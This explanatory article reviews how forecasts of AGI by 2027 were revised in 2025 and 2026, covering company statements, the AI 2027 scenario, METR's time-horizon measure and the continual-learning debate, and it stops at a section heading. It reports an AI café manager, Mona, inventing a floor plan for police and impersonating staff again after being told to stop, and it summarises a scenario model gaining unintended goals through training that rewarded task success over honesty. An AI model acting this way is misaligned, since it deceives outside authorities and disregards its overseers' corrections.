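# How forecasts of AGI by 2027 were revised in 2025 and 2026, and what this meant for AI safety strategy

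## What did forecasts of AGI by 2027 claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. In early 2025, the heads of several AI companies and some outside forecasters expected AGI within two to four years, and 2027 became the year most associated with that expectation. The arrival date determines how much time is left for people working on AI safety to find ways to keep such systems under human control and prevent them from doing serious harm. The forecasts differed considerably in what they predicted and in how confident the forecasters were.

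### What the companies expected

Much of the optimism came from a new kind of language model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a preview of one such model, o1, in September 2024 and announced a stronger successor, o3, that December. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 blog post that the company had moved into "the next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning" (quoted in *Sam Altman reaffirms OpenAI's work towards superintelligence*, 2025).

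Altman went further in the same post, writing, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". He added that the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, might "join the workforce" that year. Time's report on the post gave OpenAI's usual definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Altman also told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which runs to January 2029, but called AGI "a very sloppy term". Rumours then spread online that OpenAI had already built it in secret. By 20 January Altman was trying to calm the excitement, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*.

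Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said at Davos that month that AI could surpass humans "in almost everything" within two to three years. According to The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025), he was unsure of the date ("I don't know if it'll be 2027") and thought it might take longer, but not much longer.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House in its policy recommendations that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. It would use every interface available to a person working digitally, and control laboratory equipment and other machinery through digital connections. It would also reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification as a capable employee would.

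In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research took Anthropic's description to mean AI that could automate virtually all AI research and development, the remote part of scientific research at most companies, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Anthropic gave no probability for its date. Redwood assumed about 50%, because "we expect" suggests at least that much but other statements from the company used weaker words such as "could".

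Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave dates after 2027. In January he said AGI, which he defined as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, was "probably three to five years away" (interview with Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). In March he said five to ten years, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI matching human intelligence 'five to ten years away'*.

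### Median, mode and the date in a story

A forecast like "late 2026 or early 2027" is hard to score without knowing how likely the speaker thought it was. Careful forecasters therefore give a timeline, a forecast of when a milestone will arrive, as a probability distribution over years. Two common summaries of the distribution are its median, the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival, and its mode, the single most likely year.

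The mode of an AGI forecast is usually earlier than the median, because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but only a little earlier, which gives the distribution a long tail. For example, a hypothetical forecaster in 2025 might give a 10% chance to AGI arriving in 2026, 20% to 2027, 12% to 2028 and 8% to 2029, and spread the other 50% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029. This forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

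The best-known forecast of the period, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), was published in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story that ends in December 2027 with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project to produce the scenario, had a mode of 2027 for AGI but a median of 2028. Co-author Eli Lifland, who has a long record in forecasting competitions, had a median of 2031. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists these medians alongside earlier and later ones.

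The story is set in 2027 because its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, Lifland explained in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). That median moved to 2028 in February 2025. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text for a general audience, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team left the story alone because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the result as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than most of what the team expected but too likely to rule out.

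Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and still 2038 at the start of 2024. Both medians moved later during 2025.

The group also found "AGI" too loose for detailed work and mostly replaced it with narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines two that recur in the later debate:

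- An **Automated Coder** can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. If the company removed all its human coders and ran this AI on 5% of its computing power, work would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. Offered the choice, the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **TED-AI** (top-expert-dominating AI) equals or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. This is the group's working definition of AGI.

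The April 2025 forecasts used an older and stricter coding milestone, the superhuman coder. A company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

### How the scenario reaches superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 the public gets its first AI agents, which look impressive in demonstrations but often fail at real tasks. Meanwhile, OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-1 with about 200 times the computation used for GPT-4, and uses it for AI research.

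AI 2027 uses a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. A multiplier of 1.5, which OpenBrain reaches in early 2026, means that one week of research with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier doesn't cover growth in computing power, which AI 2027 estimates is responsible for about half of all AI progress. AI research does not speed up that growth in the short run, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

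By January 2027 a second model, Agent-2, has tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. China steals it in February, and the race that follows makes both China and the United States reluctant to slow down. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and runs 200,000 copies of it, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need scarce computing power and somebody still has to decide which ones are worth running. AI 2027 calls this skill research taste.

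OpenBrain next trains its models in that skill. The multiplier reaches 10 in June and 25 in August. By then, AI can do every cognitive part of AI research at a superhuman level. Agent-4 arrives in September, when the multiplier reaches about 50, or a year of algorithmic progress every week. AI becomes vastly better than the best human researcher in November and superintelligent in December.

Agent-4 also has goals that its makers did not intend, because training rewarded success at tasks far more reliably than it rewarded honesty. A whistleblower leaks the evidence in October, and from there the scenario has two endings. The company keeps racing in one, while in the other it slows down and humans remain in control.

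AI 2027 puts only nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. It describes this pace as roughly a median guess and says progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. A reader can accept the sequence (coding first, then research, then everything else) but reject the dates. Someone who expects AI to take over coding in 2032 may still expect the rest to follow quickly.

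### How METR measures a time horizon

The forecasters relied heavily on one graph to date that first step. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published it in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate.

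The researchers first assembled 170 tasks, nearly all involving software, to measure how long each takes people. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded. Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer sets of tasks succeeded. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those times themselves.

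Each model then tried each task about eight times. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the team described the decline with a logistic curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers choose *h* and β to fit each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, which σ turns into a 50% chance of success, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. It was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of one hour can do tasks of only 10 to 15 minutes with 80% reliability.

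GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The paper's later revision gives o3 a horizon of 110 minutes. Between those two models, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). Part of the gain came from models learning to recover from mistakes. Of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, the researchers attributed 12 to the model repeating an action that had already failed. Of 32 failed runs by o1, they attributed two to this.

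A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and a model may need far less time. A one-hour horizon does not mean that AI can replace an hour of an experienced employee's work. When METR tested tasks from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained that code, and AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, those with unclear feedback or information they had to seek out, although they improved on these at a similar rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that human time cannot fully measure difficulty, since AI does some very long human tasks quickly and fails at some simple spatial ones.

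Even so, forecasters had little else as good to extrapolate. One older approach used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI would need. A 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra took this approach and gave a median date of 2050. Ordinary benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the top. The time horizon has no top score, puts very different tasks on one scale, and had grown steadily for six years. The AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, though Kokotajlo was "quite nervous" about relying on it so much.

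### How the trend became a date

METR's own extrapolation gave a later date than 2027. If the trend continued, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the research published with the scenario, added assumptions that led to an earlier date.

The AI 2027 timelines forecast estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete would double every 4.5 months. This was a compromise between the long-run trend of seven months and the roughly 3.5 months seen since 2024, which was based on few data points. The forecast also gave a 40 to 45% chance that growth would accelerate, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. It argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. It also predicted that AI would speed up AI research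 before it could do all the coding.

Even without that last effect, these choices shift the forecast by years. The best public model in March 2025 had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months, or 250 working hours, which is ten doublings away. Ten doublings would take until early 2031 at seven months each, or until the end of 2028 at 4.5 months each. If the first took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, they would be complete by the summer of 2027.

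Lifland thought the milestone would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, more than sixteen doublings away. Under accelerating growth, the horizon would still reach that length by spring 2028. Even infinitely many doublings would take no more than 45 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite by the end of 2028. The forecasters' reason for accepting this was that if AI will one day beat humans at tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some point. But that does not establish when the acceleration starts, and six years of data were too few to tell.

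A second method started from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour AI research tasks. The forecasters expected AI to match the best humans on these tasks in about 2026. They then estimated how long AI would take to master what the benchmark leaves out, such as very large codebases or work without ready-made tests. Lifland's median guesses for these gaps add up to about three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress, but AI's help with its own development would shorten that.

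For Lifland the two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland did not fully trust either, moved the forecast to 2030 to allow for errors and missing factors, and added a year to get from there to AGI. The final forecasts of April 2025 were these:

| Forecaster | Superhuman coder, median | 80% interval | AGI, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | not given | 2028 |
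| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 | not given |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 | 2031 |
| FutureSearch (three forecasters) | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 | not given |

### Who disagreed

The last row shows disagreement within the project's own research. FutureSearch's professional forecasters used the same list of gaps as Lifland and Jurkovic but thought most would take longer to close. They expected AI to need about 18 months of progress to learn to work without outside feedback, while Lifland estimated six months and Jurkovic three.

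Academic researchers' forecasts were even further from 2027. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, the combined answers gave a 10% chance that AI would outperform humans at most tasks by 2027, as Time reported. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. These milestones sound similar, but the dates are 69 years apart, and the results also varied with how the survey framed the question. The AI Futures Project concluded that most experts had not thought much about the subject, which is a fair reason to distrust the exact years. The survey also predates reasoning models. These weaknesses do not make the researchers' answers evidence for AGI by 2027, though a 10% chance of something so consequential is still substantial.

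Others objected that the claims were too confident. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, rejected Altman's suggestion that building AGI was basically a solved problem. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, thought there was too much uncertainty for "categorical declarations" and pointed to the difficulties of robotics. Robin Li, head of the Chinese company Baidu, had said in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away.

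Some people who took AGI seriously still doubted the 2027 date. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research put the chance of Anthropic's "powerful AI" arriving by early 2027 at about 6%, though it thought AI at least that capable would more likely than not arrive within ten years. METR's trend at the time implied that AI would complete 16-hour tasks with 50% reliability by the end of 2026. For Anthropic's forecast to come true, AI would have had to take over virtually all research engineering by about the same time, which would have required much faster progress or a breakthrough.

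Hassabis's doubts were about abilities that a graph of software tasks might not show. He told Kantrowitz that current models were strong in some areas but surprisingly weak in others, and that they lacked long-term memory and the ability to plan at several levels. He also thought an AGI should be able to invent its own scientific conjectures, as Einstein did with relativity, and that the systems of January 2025 were still far from that.

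## Is AI's inability to learn on the job a reason to expect AGI later?

Hassabis's complaint about long-term memory was part of a wider argument that grew during 2025. People usually get better at a job over months of doing it, as they find out what colleagues want and which mistakes to avoid. Language models don't improve this way, because developers fix their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before release, and whatever a model picks up in one conversation is gone by the next. Researchers call the missing ability to improve lastingly from experience "continual learning". If AGI requires it and nobody knows how to build it, models could keep rising on METR's graph for years without replacing the people who do such tasks for a living.

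### Patel's argument

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, made the best-known case for expecting AGI later. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) begins with the more than a hundred hours he had spent building tools with language models to tidy up interview transcripts, pick clips to post online and help write essays. These are short, text-only jobs that ought to suit a language model. He rated the results five out of ten, and the rating did not improve with practice.

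Patel's human editors did improve. They noticed what the audience liked and adjusted, and nobody had to design a training programme for each part of their job. Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, look into their own failures and pick up small refinements as they go, and that raw intelligence matters less.

Models can learn a little on the job within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, the model's first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote a passage and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good. The model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

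Users can try to make up for AI's inability to learn on the job with written instructions, which Patel thinks are a poor substitute. He compares it to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose the teacher instead sent each student away at the first mistake and gave notes on what went wrong to a new student who had never played. No student would learn the saxophone by reading the notes, however good they became.

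Summaries have a similar weakness, because they can omit the reasons for earlier decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, condenses a long session into a summary so that it can keep working. Patel found that it would often undo an improvement he had worked hard to find with the model, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected worse losses outside software, where less of the relevant knowledge is written down.

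The remaining option is further training. Developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, but someone has to build a practice environment and a scoring method for each skill. A smarter model might one day turn general feedback into its own exercises, though Patel thought this sounded very hard and doubted it would work across many kinds of task.

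He concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. By contrast, Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him on the podcast that even if progress stalled completely, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years.

Hardly anyone disputed that models lacked continual learning. Patel's claims that most jobs need it and that it will take long to build are weaker. His evidence for the first came largely from one unusual line of work, and his evidence for the second was mainly that there was no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models.

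### The dates he would bet on

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He also gave even odds that by 2032 it would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar role. For example, after six months an AI video editor would know his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

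The 2028 date has more to do with computer use, meaning operating ordinary software through a screen, than with continual learning. Patel gave several reasons to expect slow progress in computer use. A model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which makes each training attempt expensive. There is also far less recorded computer use to train on than internet text. Even ideas that look simple take time to get working, as when OpenAI needed two years to get from GPT-4 to o1. He thought computer use in 2025 was about as advanced as language models had been at the time of GPT-2, four years before GPT-4.

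He had less evidence for 2032. Seven years seemed long enough to him for someone to find a method, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years before his forecast.

These dates are late only by the standards of *AI 2027*. Patel expected continual learning to make AI far more powerful very quickly, because copies of a model working throughout the economy could pool what they learned. The model would in effect learn every job at once, and might become superintelligent without any new algorithms. He also thought misaligned superintelligence in 2028 was plausible enough to justify preparing for it. If AGI did not arrive by about 2030, however, he expected its yearly probability to fall sharply, because training compute could not keep growing fourfold a year. The world could then stay fairly normal into the 2040s.

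### A gap of degree

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected the main replies to Patel's essay and added his own. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with much of the essay, and his median estimate for when AI's effects would become extreme was also roughly 2032. But he disagreed that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from human learning. People on the job see for themselves, or hear from a colleague, that something went well or badly, and they adjust. Training could adjust a model in response to similar feedback.

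Greenblatt thought it would currently work worse for two reasons. Models are poor at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for passing their own checks. They also have low sample efficiency, meaning they learn little from each example. He thought both were improving. The distinction matters for forecasting because a weakness in something models can already do may shrink steadily as they get better, whereas someone would have to invent a missing mechanism. Greenblatt did not say how large the weakness was or how quickly it was shrinking.

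But his calculation suggests that AI may not need to close this gap first. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and companies would soon train models with 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as efficiently as the best humans, using a similar amount of computation to the brain, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt expected AI to automate its own research before that, making up for inefficient learning with more data, more computation and many practice environments. He added that other obstacles limited AI on most useful tasks. In software engineering, AI could not yet match a person given three hours, usually because it was confused or bad at working independently.

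Mowshowitz thought better technique would fix much of what frustrated Patel. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model someone's style, the user can start every session with a collection of them. A programmer who wants to keep an optimisation can explain it in a code comment, which the model will read before making changes. The saxophone comparison also overlooks that a user can restart a model from the same state as many times as necessary. Mowshowitz offered these as suggestions and admitted that he did not yet know whether the code comments worked. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, leaned towards longer timelines but thought this sort of limitation could last right up until somebody discovers a trick that removes it.

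### Could automated research close the gap?

Kokotajlo told Patel that their forecasts were much closer than they looked. He expected a superhuman AI coder in early 2028, and thought this was roughly as hard to achieve as Patel's milestone of an AI that can complete a tax return. Their one serious disagreement was over continual learning. Kokotajlo gave it even odds of arriving by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did.

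His reason was that AI speeds up its own development in *AI 2027*, so an invention that seems due in 2032 at the normal pace could come within months of the superhuman coder. In the scenario, continual learning arrives gradually. Developers retrain their models weekly, and later daily, on recent data that includes records of real work. A better method replaces this clumsy retraining in mid-2027.

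The reply assumes that AI can do research at the highest level before it can learn as people do, which Patel did not accept in 2025.

### What Karpathy, Sutton and Sutskever thought was missing

That autumn, three eminent researchers told Patel on his podcast that current AI lacked something basic. They had different gaps in mind, though they could easily be heard as agreeing that continual learning was the bottleneck. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Patel's interviews dominated discussion inside the industry.

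Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AI agents, by which he meant something like an employee or intern, "just don't work" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He said they were not intelligent enough, handled images and other non-text material poorly, could not operate a computer, and had no continual learning. He thought fixing all of this would take about a decade. In his own programming, the trouble came more from what coding agents had already learned than from forgetting, because they had absorbed so many examples of the usual way to do things that they kept misreading an unusual project. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that agents able to replace humans were not coming in 2025 but pointed out that very good coding agents had already arrived.

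Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected to the training method. Patel paraphrased his view in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, but warned that Sutton might not put it that way. On this view, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built environments to learn Excel, so companies are scaling up the wrong thing. In a 2025 paper, *The Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver of Google DeepMind had argued that agents should learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards that come from the environment rather than from human judgement. According to the passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, they believed that today's technology, given the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation, so they were not arguing for a long wait.

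Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, was most concerned about generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He told Patel in November that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". In the same conversation, which Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, they discussed his company's plan for a model that learns from deployment.

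A model that permanently stored every correction would solve the problem Patel described, that models lose what they learn when a session ends. But it might still apply each correction only to nearly identical cases, which was Sutskever's concern, or rely on corrections from people instead of learning from the results of its own actions, which was Sutton's. A better memory also would not enable it to operate a computer, as Karpathy wanted. The interviews are decent evidence that models differed from people in important ways, but weaker evidence that any one of these differences would delay AGI, or for how long.

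### Why train a model to use Excel?

Patel (2025) drew a similar conclusion from how AI companies were spending their money in a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published on 2 December. The companies were training models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers a program can check. A supply chain of firms had grown up to build practice environments for skills such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this effort contradicted the belief that AGI was near. Teaching models these skills in advance makes sense only if they won't soon be able to learn on the job, and in that case AGI is not imminent.

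Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's job was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this didn't solve the problem, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a worker does a hundred small tasks like this a day, which change from one day to the next. Building a training process for each would cost more than it saved. Employers want someone who can generalise from a spoken explanation.

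Patel rejected the reply that companies need these methods only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve continual learning. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. He also took the training in office skills as a sign that companies expected models to keep learning poorly on the job, since an AI researcher does not need to make PowerPoint slides. He accepted that it is efficient to teach some skills, such as using a browser, once and share them among all copies of a model, but he thought people underestimated how much of a job is specific to one company.

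He predicted that a company would release something called continual learning in 2026, but that matching humans at it could take another five to ten years. This fits his earlier bet on 2032. He expected AGI, which he defined as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two.

Amodei gave Patel a different explanation for the practice environments. He said that Anthropic builds varied environments to get skills that carry over to new tasks, and does not intend to cover every skill one by one. He compared this to the early GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and generalised badly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a pattern in a list of house sizes and prices.

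If so, Patel's choice between learning on the job and training in advance leaves out a third possibility, that enough advance training makes a model good at learning new things. One could test this by checking whether models trained in more environments learn to use an unfamiliar tool faster. Amodei said that Anthropic already saw substantial generalisation from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't, but he gave no measurements. Patel's inference from spending is also uncertain, because customers will pay for a model that is good at Excel whether or not AGI is near.

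### Coding agents succeeded without it

Events soon contradicted the most pessimistic readings of these interviews. In December 2025, two months after saying that agents didn't work, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". New coding agents could carry out substantial projects alone, which later helped bring forecasts forward again. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said this happened without any progress that he could see on continual learning. More data and computation had made mistakes rarer at each step, and small gains in reliability add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error in only 37% of attempts, compared with 90% for an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

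Amodei concluded that coding agents had never needed to learn on the job. The model's lack of a year's experience at the company was not among the main complaints he heard. Patel answered that programming is a special case, because the codebase serves as an external memory. Much of what a programmer learns in the first six months can be read there, and few other jobs leave such a record. Amodei thought this only showed that reading can replace months of experience when the information is available.

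Both can be right. If so, the question is how much of the knowledge used in other jobs people have written down, or could. In June 2025 Patel already expected session summaries to work better in software than elsewhere, but he underestimated how much money models could make without continual learning. In his December essay he expected AI companies to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. Wiblin reported that by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course to pass an annual rate of $200 billion by the end of that year.

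### A vending machine, a shop and a café

Outside programming, AI performance in mid-2026 depended greatly on how well the work was defined. GDPval, an OpenAI test, consists of self-contained computer tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In September 2025, the best models beat the human professionals' work about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in under 5% of cases. The later graders were AI models rather than people, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the improvement was large. Each task has clear instructions and ends when the model submits its answer, so a model can do well without remembering anything afterwards.

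Running a business is much less tidy. Wiblin went through several attempts to test it, as they stood in early July:

- **Vending-Bench 2** is a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as possible from a vending machine. Models typically finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000.
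- **AI Village** gives models real projects to manage, alone or in groups. Over one to two years they raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. They spent too long planning and too little time doing.
- **AA-Briefcase**, which was new at the time, sets about a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files. Claude Fable 5 led the field but met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

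Andon Labs went further and put AI in charge of two real businesses. At its café in Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. The café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries. But Mona also sent the police a made-up floor plan, sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and bought 120 eggs, which the café had no way to cook. In two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

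The company's shop in San Francisco, run by a Claude-based manager called Luna, went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning. Most new cafés with human owners fail too, so the loss alone doesn't prove much, and Luna's odd mistakes are more informative.

These cases only partly match Patel's diagnosis. Mona impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence, was told to stop, and then tried again under another employee's name. A person who had learned from the correction would not do that. But a better memory would not have stopped Mona from inventing a floor plan, and Luna's neglect of strategy looks more like poor judgement than forgetfulness. In Vending-Bench 2, models don't stop to work out how to win the game, though a sensible human would do so on the first attempt.

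Wiblin's own explanation is that these jobs provide little feedback. A program can check code in seconds, while the results of a business decision may take months to appear and may never be clear. That makes it hard to train a model for such work in advance, and would also slow learning on the job. The models were plainly improving, from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" in Wiblin's words, but no available test could show whether the gap between their performance on these jobs and on tidy tasks was narrowing or widening.

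### Attempts to give models a lasting memory

Developers can store what a model learns in two places. One is the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. Amodei described learning within it as a weaker, shorter-term version of human learning on the job. A context of a million tokens (pieces of words) holds about as much as a person could read in days or weeks, and he saw the engineering needed to train and run models with longer contexts as the only barrier to them. Patel was unconvinced because users reported that models performed worse with very long contexts. Amodei said this can happen when a developer trains a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle.

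A model could also store what it learns in its weights. By continually updating them, it could in principle build up skills over years, but neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm. Sutton and Javed hold that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent's picture of it will always need updating, however much the agent learned beforehand. Sutton estimates that language models make up about a quarter of intelligence.

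Amodei disagrees that such a change is needed. In February 2026 he thought that broad training and long contexts might be enough to produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center". He also thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. When asked how long it would take for an AI to be as good as a video editor with six months' experience of working for Patel, he gave roughly even odds of one to three years.

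### Patel's change of mind

By November 2026 Patel had abandoned his forecast, though he kept much of his diagnosis. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

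AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, did much to persuade Patel. AI had solved it despite showing little sign that it could ask profound new questions or open up new fields. Patel argues that AI research needs those abilities even less than mathematics does, because a company wants a training recipe that measurably works, whether or not anyone understands why, and can find one by patiently trying combinations of known ideas.

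Patel still held that the lack of basic learning abilities made models less productive. He said in a follow-up discussion later that month that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) no longer expected this to delay AI research, because a program can measure much of what researchers are trying to improve. It can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He thought AI that was good at raising such scores might make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the systems at the end of that year would be generally capable in the way people are.

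This is close to what Kokotajlo had told Patel in June 2025, and to the idea Patel had found implausible that December. The results in mathematics weakened his old objection because they showed AI solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, even though it still learned less efficiently than a child. They did not show that AI can invent a better way of learning. In a response to the essay, Cindy Wu argued that the hard part of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that his study of models' initial training on text, covering 2019 to 2026, had found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and computer-generated text, both of which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. This answers Wu's argument for text prediction,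 but less well for the sort of judgement that Mona and Luna lacked.

The lack of continual learning is therefore a strong reason to expect a delay only if AI needs continual learning to automate AI research. The evidence so far doesn't settle this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concluded from the first results of Epoch AI's InnovationEval that AI could not yet automate this work. When Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil in late November, they differed mainly on the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, so people could still be doing some jobs that depend on long experience well after 2032.

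## Did AI tools slow down experienced programmers?

In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up AI research long before it can do the research alone. When the scenario came out, there was little good evidence that AI sped up skilled programmers even on their ordinary work. Peng and colleagues had found a 56% speed-up, but their test was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming and probably common in a model's training data. Other researchers had counted lines of code or finished changes in real projects and found increases of 14 to 51%. But those counts can rise without more work getting done, because AI may write longer code or a programmer may split one job into several.

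METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon graph, ran a trial in the first half of 2025 to avoid both problems. The trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down without their noticing.

### How METR ran the trial

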